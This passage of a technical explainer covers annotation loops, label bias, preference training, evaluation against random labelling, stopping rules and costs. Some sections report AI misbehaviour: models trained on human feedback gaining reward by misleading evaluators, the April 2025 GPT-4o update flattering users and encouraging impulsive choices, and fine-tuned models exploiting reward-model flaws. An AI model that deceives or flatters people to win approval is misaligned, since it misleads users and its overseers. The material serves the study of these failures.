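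Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward model, full passages, a newer language model and a prompt to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the exploitation didn't return, so the shortened passages alone can't explain it. The researchers didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

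The measurements still show that people judged the trained models' outputs less accurately, but they are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would produce such outputs. Annotation loops may have some of the same weakness, because they select cases the model can't yet answer well, where persuasion may be easier to learn than correctness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement,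 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The warning signs were weak because some of the checks had the same bias as the training. Users seemed to like the new model in a trial before release, which included their ratings among its measures. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

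Users chose which answers to rate, so the labels weren't selected by uncertainty. The update also combined several changes, and OpenAI's account doesn't measure how much the ratings contributed. The account does show how a preference in people's feedback can pass through training and testing without anyone stopping it.

### Annotators who see a model's answer

Many annotation tools show people a suggested label to confirm or change. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of these suggestions on 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to mark themes in 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines, with five people per quote. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions either as text (with or without a note that they came from AI) or as labels already highlighted.

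The crowd's majority labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's when annotators worked without suggestions, and with 81–87% when they had them. The number of quotes assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save time, though part of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

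Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. A developer who tested a model on labels it had suggested would see a much higher score only because of the suggestions.

Showing annotators the model's suggested labels is likely to do most harm on uncertain cases. If annotators are right 80% of the time on their own and accept half of all suggestions without checking, their accuracy rises to 88.5% on cases where the model is right 97% of the time, but falls to 67.5% on uncertain cases where it is right 55% of the time. The added errors are wrong suggestions that annotators accepted, so training on them reinforces the model's existing mistakes.

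Crowdworkers can also ask a language model about a case themselves, and the developer then can't see or hide its suggestion. If several of them use the same model, their labels will tend to agree. Cohen's kappa would rise even if the labels got worse, so high agreement is weak evidence of quality unless the annotators worked independently.

### What uncertainty-based loops have tested

Direct evidence from loops of this kind covers only part of the chain from a wrong label to a worse model.

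| Link | Tested in an uncertainty-based loop? | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels cancel the benefit of selection | Yes | Image classifiers with simulated annotators |
| Reward models learn annotators' biases | No | Theory and existing preference data |
| Training makes the bias stronger | No | Single rounds of optimisation |
| New outputs make annotators less accurate | No | One human study, with disputed training |
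| Suggestions sway annotators | No | Crowdworkers labelling a fixed set of quotes |
| Selection misses the bias it has learned | No | Inference from how uncertainty scores work |

A full test would need biased annotators, several rounds and a comparison with random selection. Asghari and colleagues ran several rounds and made that comparison, but their simulated annotator made errors at random.

### Preventing and repairing bad labels

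Hiding the model's prediction from annotators is the best-supported remedy. Schroeder and colleagues' control group worked this way, and since suggestions saved no time, hiding them should add little. Hiding predictions can't stop annotators from consulting a model of their own, and it doesn't help when the task is to judge the model's answer, because the answer itself can persuade them.

Mixing in cases with known answers works only if those cases can reveal the error. Schroeder and colleagues included check questions on which 13 or 14 out of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these questions, with no significant difference between those who saw suggested labels and those who didn't. The questions tested basic understanding and did not detect the shift in the labels. Better checks would include cases where the suggested label is known to be wrong.

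To test annotators for length bias, a developer could seed pairs that give the same answer in a short and a long form. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models with such pairs, made by having a language model lengthen correct answers to mathematics questions. If annotators chose the long form in 60 of 100 pairs, that would be two standard errors from an even split.

Another option is to have people label old cases again. If the new label replaces the old one, the benefit depends on two numbers: e, the annotator's error rate, and h, the share of rechecked cases whose labels are wrong. A recheck corrects a wrong label with probability 1 − e and spoils a right one with probability e. The average number of errors removed per recheck is:

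h × (1 − e) − (1 − h) × e = h − e

If annotators mislabel 30% of cases, rechecking random cases doesn't reduce the number of errors on average, because the new labels are wrong as often as the old ones. Rechecking cases of which 60% are wrong removes an average of 0.3 errors per case.

Al Forhad and Shi look for wrong labels among cases that lie close to the decision boundary or whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. With 30% of labels wrong, rechecking these cases raised accuracy on handwritten digits to 95%, compared with 88% for random cases. When the errors were consistent mix-ups, such as labelling a 7 as a 1, accuracy after 50 rounds was 70.1% with no rechecking, 74.2% with random rechecking and 84.9% with their method. The formula doesn't account for the gain from random rechecking, which may be partly due to chance.

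These repairs work only if the second label is independent of the first. An annotator who believes longer answers are better will probably choose the longer one again. Comparing a case with its neighbours won't expose the mistake either if annotators made it on the neighbours too. Finding systematic errors takes a different judge, such as an expert who labels a random sample without seeing the earlier labels.

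Changing the loss is attractive because it needs no new labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, where ε is the share of flipped labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the label reversed] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, because the contributions of the reversed labels cancel. But the developer has to know ε, the share of labels that are flipped, and it has to be the same for every pair. The correction can make a systematic error worse. If annotators choose padded answers 60% of the time and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped, the correction raises the preference for padded answers to (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.2), or 67%.

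A loss function can also improve results without identifying the bad labels. In tests reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on pairs with flipped labels no more often than chance would predict, so a developer couldn't use them to decide which labels to recheck.

If the bias is known, developers can subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making sycophancy more common, but they didn't train a model with it, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two corrections for length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

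To trace errors to batches, the developer needs to record each label's round, annotator and guidelines, the model that selected the case, and any suggestion the annotator saw. When an audit finds a systematic error, the developer can then find every label made under the same conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did when they revised their guidelines and had earlier posts labelled again. The reasons for tracing are mostly practical, and no controlled test shows how much it helps. Correcting the labels also doesn't change which cases the faulty model selected for later batches. To fix that, the developer would have to go back to the model from before the error and select those batches again.

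## Testing the loop against random labelling and deciding when to stop

A model usually improves with each round of an annotation loop, even if the selection rule is useless, because each round adds labels. The rule's contribution is the difference between the loop's results and the results of training on the same number of randomly chosen cases. Measuring that difference requires labelling some randomly chosen cases, and most live projects never label enough of them.

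### A parallel run with random labels

In a fair test, two runs start from the same pretrained model, the same first labels and the same pool. Annotators label cases picked by the selection rule in one run and cases drawn at random in the other. Both models are retrained after the same number of labels and tuned with equal care.

The same people should label the cases for both runs, from one shuffled queue that doesn't show which run a case belongs to. Otherwise practice, tiredness or a change in the guidelines can favour one run, as may have happened when the two nurses labelled all their random sentences first. Recording the time spent on each case lets the developer compare the runs at equal labelling time as well as at equal numbers of labels.

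Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) point out in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* that a random run large enough to show whether selection helps uses up the labels that selection was supposed to save. A small pilot may not show this reliably. When they simulated loops for classifying questions by type, entropy sampling did worse than random selection for all three of their models with a tenth of the pool labelled, but better for all three with a fifth labelled.

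Reusing the random audit partly solves this problem. If 50 cases in every batch of 500 are random, the loop has 500 random labels after ten rounds. A fresh model trained on those labels can be compared with the loop's model from the first round. This provides a small random run without any extra labelling, but it covers only the early part of the curve. The same audit cases can't also serve as the test set.

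### A test set drawn at random

Labelled cases held back as a test set do not represent the whole pool, because the loop deliberately selects the cases the model is least certain about. Suppose a model gets 98% of the easier nine-tenths of the pool right and 60% of the harder tenth. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 94.2%, but its measured accuracy is 67.6% if 80% of the held-back cases come from the harder tenth.

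A test set like this also distorts the comparison with random labelling, because it resembles the training data of only one of the two runs. The mistake is easy to make. For example, Tsvigun and colleagues' annotation tool tests on a split of the labelled data when the user supplies no test set.

Weighting can correct the bias if every case had a known chance of selection. In the example, each easy case gets a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 and each hard case a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, which brings the estimate back to 94.2%. But top-k selection gives most of the pool no chance of being chosen, so weighting can't correct for confident mistakes that never entered the test set.

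Active testing builds on this correction. It chooses test cases deliberately so that fewer labels are needed to estimate a model's error accurately. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) picks the cases with a second, often smaller, model that learns only from examples in its prompt. This worked well compared with uniformly random testing, except where many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

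For a rare category, a purely random test set may contain too few positives to be useful. If 1% of the pool is positive, 1,000 random cases contain about ten positives, so finding one more raises the share found by about ten percentage points. It makes sense to add random cases from those the model scores highly, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Several runs and a check on other abilities

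Fine-tuning the same model twice can give quite different results. In Oh and colleagues' tests with the Beaver reward model, Gemma-2B's average win rate was 0.55 with random pairs and 0.76 with selected ones. Each average covers three runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. With the same spread, a gap of that size would need about eight runs on each side to reach two standard errors.

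Retraining on labels already collected takes computing time but no new annotation. It shows how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on which cases the loop selected. Measuring that requires repeating the whole loop, which is expensive with human annotators but not in a simulation.

Some training runs fail to converge. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, by Margatina and Aletras, points out that a model from such a run gives meaningless uncertainty scores, so its next batch is in effect random. Researchers have no agreed rule for when to restart these runs. A developer should choose a rule before the test and apply it to both the uncertainty-based and the random-labelling runs, since restarting only the disappointing ones would bias the result.

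Oh and colleagues' results also show why a test needs to cover abilities outside the task. With the weak DeBERTa reward model as annotator, Qwen3-1.7B trained on random pairs reached a win rate of 0.98 for avoiding harm, but its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 5.3 points. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with the same annotator replied with a remark about an election.

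In that experiment, the model that labelled the pairs also judged the final answers, so answers that exploited its weaknesses counted as improvements. Using a separate judge, preferably human, would make the test better. Even then, whether selected pairs beat random ones can depend on which measure matters more. When GPT-5-mini labelled pairs for harmlessness, random pairs gave a higher win rate for all three models, but selected pairs gave higher benchmark accuracy for all three.

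### Labels chosen by one model and used by another

Labelled data often outlasts the model that selected it. Lowell and colleagues tested how well data selected by one model works for training another. They used three text classifiers that were standard at the time: a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a single boundary, and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. They also tested two models that tag names in text, a CRF and a neural network. Each model selected data for itself and for the others. The labels came from existing datasets, and each result is an average of ten runs.

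The table gives some of their results for uncertainty sampling with a fifth of the pool labelled. The scores are accuracy, except in the last row, which gives F1.

| Task | Model trained | Random data | Data it selected | Data another model selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | LSTM | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 (SVM), 85.8 (CNN) |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 (SVM), 65.8 (CNN) |
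| Customer reviews | CNN | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 (SVM), 71.5 (LSTM) |
| Names in text (OntoNotes) | CRF | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 (neural network) |

Across the classification results, selected data beat random data in 60.9% of cases when the model trained on its own choices, but in only 37.5% when it trained on another model's. In one of the worst transfers, the CNN reached 65.2% accuracy when trained on customer reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs, compared with 74.1% when trained on random reviews. Results were much better for name tagging, where selection gave consistent gains even when one model trained on data chosen by another.

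Lowell and colleagues found that at least one of the three selection rules they tried beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and amount of data. But a live project has to choose its rule in advance, and may not choose one that beats random selection. Small details also affected the results. The team at first got very different results from an earlier study with a similar design, and traced much of the discrepancy to the ready-made word vectors the models started from.

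These models are far smaller than today's language models, which share much more of their training data and may be unsure about more of the same cases. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that Llama-2 and its LoRA version were most uncertain about different cases, so a developer shouldn't rely on that overlap. A team that expects to replace its model within the year has good reason to keep a sizeable random share in each batch.

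### What simulated loops leave out

Lowell and colleagues' experiments were simulations, like most of the evidence on annotation loops. Simulations treat all cases as equally quick to label, and they differ from live loops in other ways that could bias the results in either direction.

Margatina and Aletras give two reasons why simulations might make selection look worse than it is. Published datasets have often been carefully cleaned, which may include discarding cases on which annotators disagreed. The remaining cases are fairly uniform, so a random subset is about as good as any other. If the dataset is messy instead, uncertainty sampling keeps picking broken or mislabelled cases, which a live team would throw out but a simulation leaves in.

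Other features of simulations make selection look more effective than it would be in practice. Researchers often start the loop with a balanced set of labels, which they can do only because they already know the answers. The data also usually comes from one period, whereas the cases in a live pool change over time.

A modest study with five selection rules, ten rounds, five repetitions and five datasets has to train 1,250 models, so researchers rarely tune each one. A developer runs the loop only once and so has time to tune it, which might change the rule that performs best.

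Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that, on balance, simulations probably understate the benefit of selection. The best direct comparison, by Chen and colleagues, suggests the opposite, because selection beat random sampling in their simulation but helped only one of the two nurses in the live test.

Simulated results also vary widely. In Margatina's thesis (2024), *Exploring Active Learning Algorithms for Data Efficient Language Models*, the best selection rules matched the accuracy of training on the full dataset with 2–15% of the labels. Other rules performed about the same whether they used 1% or 15% of the data.

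*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports a more recent simulation, in which small "student" models learn from text that a much larger "teacher" generates, and the student's own scores guide what the teacher works on. Selecting cases by uncertainty alone outperformed random selection and did at least as well as having a language model score the cases. Two methods meant to add variety, including BADGE, were not much better than random. This is nearly the reverse of Bhatt and colleagues' results, where variety helped and uncertainty mostly didn't.

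The study also plots accuracy on school mathematics against the number of tokens the teacher reads and writes, which is a closer measure of cost than the number of labels. A team running a live loop could plot accuracy against annotators' hours.

### Diminishing returns

A learning curve shows how performance changes as labels accumulate. It often roughly follows a *power law*, in which the error is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of labels and b sets how quickly the error falls. Suppose the error rate is 2 ÷ √n, so b is 0.5:

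| Labels | Error rate | Extra labels for each percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | – |
| 1,600 | 5% | 240 |
| 6,400 | 2.5% | 1,920 |
| 25,600 | 1.25% | 15,360 |

Halving the error always takes four times as many labels. With b at 0.25 it would take 16 times as many, and with b at 0.1 about 1,000 times. Real error curves also flatten out above zero. For example, if 4% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect model has a measured error rate of 4%.

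A selection rule can improve such a curve in two ways. It can lower the whole curve without changing b. For example, if the error became 1.55 ÷ √n, the loop would need 40% fewer labels than random selection at every level of accuracy. It can instead increase b, so that the saving grows as the loop goes on. Bisection on a line does even better than a larger b, but its assumptions rarely hold. Few studies of language models have measurements over a wide enough range of label counts to tell these patterns apart.

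For a while, more preference training seemed to help very little. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. Its results in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off, although the rewards kept rising. Larger models also benefited less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

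But their curve tracks the number of prompts, not human labels. The reward model had already been trained on its labels before this stage began, so the plateau doesn't show that more labels wouldn't have helped. In a separate test, reward models for mathematics kept improving almost linearly as Hou and colleagues increased the number of questions towards 11,000. Adding new questions worked better than adding more solutions to the same ones.

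More data can even do harm. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% and then 50% made the model noticeably worse, which it attributes to a scarcity of good prompts. Here too, the figures measure training data rather than human judgements.

Asghari and colleagues plotted performance against the number of comparisons, but used a reward model in place of human annotators. Even the conventional offline method kept improving slowly as its labels increased towards 200,000. No one has yet plotted a language model's performance across that many comparisons with live annotators.

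### From a million labels to a billion

Asghari and colleagues project that their online method, which matched 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000, would match a billion with one million. They fitted the same formula to both methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n ÷ a)^(−b)

Here w(n) is the win rate against the original model after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. When n equals a, the win rate is 0.5, meaning no improvement. The win rate approaches 1 as n grows, and does so faster when b is larger.

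Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels, m, that would match n online ones:

m = a(offline) × [n ÷ a(online)]^(b(online) ÷ b(offline))

The number of online labels, n, grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to one million. For the gain, m/n, to grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, m must grow 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to one billion. The ratio of the exponents must therefore be ln 5,000 ÷ ln 50, or about 2.2.

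The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. The next table keeps the 10-fold gain at 20,000 labels and changes only the ratio.

| Online exponent ÷ offline exponent | Offline labels that match 1 million online | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 million | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71-fold |
| 2.0 | 500 million | 500-fold |
| 2.2 | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500-fold |

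The experiment used 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each. The projection therefore extends the online curve to five times its measured range, a large but not absurd extrapolation, and the offline curve to 5,000 times its measured range.

The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 1. If the offline method levelled off at 0.9, no number of offline labels could match an online model that passed 0.9, and the gain would have no meaningful value. If the online method levelled off first, the gain would stop growing. Measurements up to 200,000 labels may not reveal either limit.

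The top of the curve is also hard to interpret because the same reward model supplied the labels and calculated the win rates. When the win rate is close to 1, the fine-tuned model may be exploiting the reward model's flaws instead of giving answers that people would prefer. The measured tenfold gain, which combines online training with selection, is much better supported than the thousandfold one.

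### What fewer labels save in money

Using fewer labels doesn't save money in the same proportion. Suppose, with invented prices, that a project needs 10,000 random labels at $2 each, or $20,000. If it selects the most uncertain cases instead, it needs only 6,000 labels, but they take longer and cost $2.60 each, or $15,600. Scoring the pool and retraining the model cost another $3,000, bringing the total to $18,600. The project therefore saves 7% of the money by using 40% fewer labels.

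At these prices, the loop saves money only if it reaches the same accuracy with fewer than about 6,540 selected labels. Checking this with a full random run would cost $20,000, far more than the $1,400 saved, so it makes sense only if the result will guide many later projects.

The comparison with random labelling depends on the price of a label. The next table varies that price, with the computing bill fixed at $3,000 and selected labels costing 30% more than random ones.

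| Price of a random label | 10,000 random labels | 6,000 selected labels plus computing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $2,000 | $4,560 | −128% |
| $2 | $20,000 | $18,600 | 7% |
| $20 | $200,000 | $159,000 | about 20% |

The saving can't exceed 22%, however expensive the labels are, because 0.6 × 1.3 is 0.78. Selection is therefore most attractive when experts do the labelling and the model is small. Tsvigun and colleagues call retraining effectively free when a small model runs on the user's own hardware. But a large model may take many GPU-hours to retrain each round, and Oh and colleagues' selection method made each cycle 20 times slower.

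### When to stop

The most direct stopping rule is to measure accuracy on a random test set after each round and stop when it levels off, but these measurements are noisy. With 1,000 test cases, if 2% switch between right and wrong from one round to the next, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. One flat round could be chance, so it is better to wait for several. Picking the best of many rounds also favours those that scored well by chance, so the final model needs a fresh test set.

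Another rule is to stop when the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. Google aimed for this in its loop for ads, but agreement levelled off before reaching that point. The rule stops the loop when the model is only as good as one expert. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of cases. An expert and a model with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would also agree on 82%. To go further, the developer has to compare the model with the majority view of several experts.

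Researchers have also looked for stopping rules that need no test labels. *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 of them on nine existing datasets, with 30 random splits of each. The table shows some of the results for SVMs.

| The loop stops when | Share of runs in which it stopped | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models agree almost perfectly on a fixed set of cases | 100% | Near the plateau |
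| No prediction changes between two rounds | 100% | Near the plateau or a little later |
| Average uncertainty over the pool is very low | 83% | Well after the plateau |
| Accuracy on the newest selected batch reaches 90% | 89% | Erratic |
| Even the most uncertain case in the pool has low entropy | 11% | Rarely stops |
| Confidence in wrong predictions falls for three rounds | 100% | Too early |

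The rule in the top row is *stabilizing predictions*. After each round, the current model and the models from the last few rounds label the same set of cases, and the loop stops when their average agreement, measured by kappa, reaches 0.99. *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (2014) presents the rule as a remedy for earlier ones, which tended to stop too late and waste annotators' work. The rule also lets the user choose how cautious to be.

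The 0.99 threshold may not suit a fine-tuned language model. With two equally common classes, it allows one prediction in 200 to differ. If only 1% of cases are positive, it allows about one in 5,000, which random variation between training runs could easily exceed. Even with Pullar-Strecker and colleagues' small neural networks, the rule failed to stop the loop on one dataset.

A model's predictions can also stop changing while they are still wrong. In Dasgupta's example of four clusters, the model stops changing at twice the lowest possible error, and any stopping rule based only on its predictions would end the loop there. Testing the model on random cases would at least reveal the remaining error.

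In *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) proposes deciding when to stop by measuring how smooth the language model's internal features are on the newly selected cases. Features are smooth if small changes to the input change them only slightly. This method also needs no labelled test set.

None of these signals takes into account what a mistake costs. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues add up the cost of the remaining errors and the cost of the labels:

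total cost = (1 − accuracy) × m × n + j × l

Another label is worth buying if its price is less than the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the cost of one mistake and by the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime.

In one of their examples, an advertiser pays $1 per label, loses $20 per mistake and will make 2,000 predictions. To cover its cost, a batch of 100 labels must raise accuracy by at least 100 ÷ (20 × 2,000), or 0.25 percentage points. If the error rate follows the 2 ÷ √n curve, the advertiser should stop at about 1,170 labels, when the error rate is 5.8%.

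In their other example, a model reads 336,000 mammograms in a year, a mistake costs an average of $10,742 and a radiologist's label costs $13.60. Avoiding one mistake therefore saves enough to pay for about 790 labels. Based on the same curve, about 413,000 labels would be worth buying, so in practice the loop would run until accuracy stopped improving. The rules that stop late did best in this example, while the two based on unchanging predictions did best in the advertiser example.

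The formula leaves out the cost of computing. If each of the advertiser's rounds also cost $50 for retraining, 100 labels would have to add 0.375 points. That is less than the standard error on a test set of 1,000 cases, so the developer can't judge a single round by its measured gain. A curve fitted to several rounds gives a more reliable estimate of the next gain, though the early rounds may fit it poorly.

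Other researchers have built the comparison of gain and cost into the loop. Ishibashi and Hino (2021), in *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability*, stop labelling when they can guarantee that a new label would change the model's error by less than the cost of annotating it. Their guarantee applies to Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about their parameters. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) stops labelling when the expected gain falls below the price of another label. With this kind of realistic stopping, mixing selected and random cases had only a very narrow advantage over random sampling alone.

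A team can restart the loop after stopping it. The cases a model is used on can change, as new kinds of clickbait appear or users ask about new subjects. Labelling a small random sample every month would show whether accuracy had fallen enough to justify another round.
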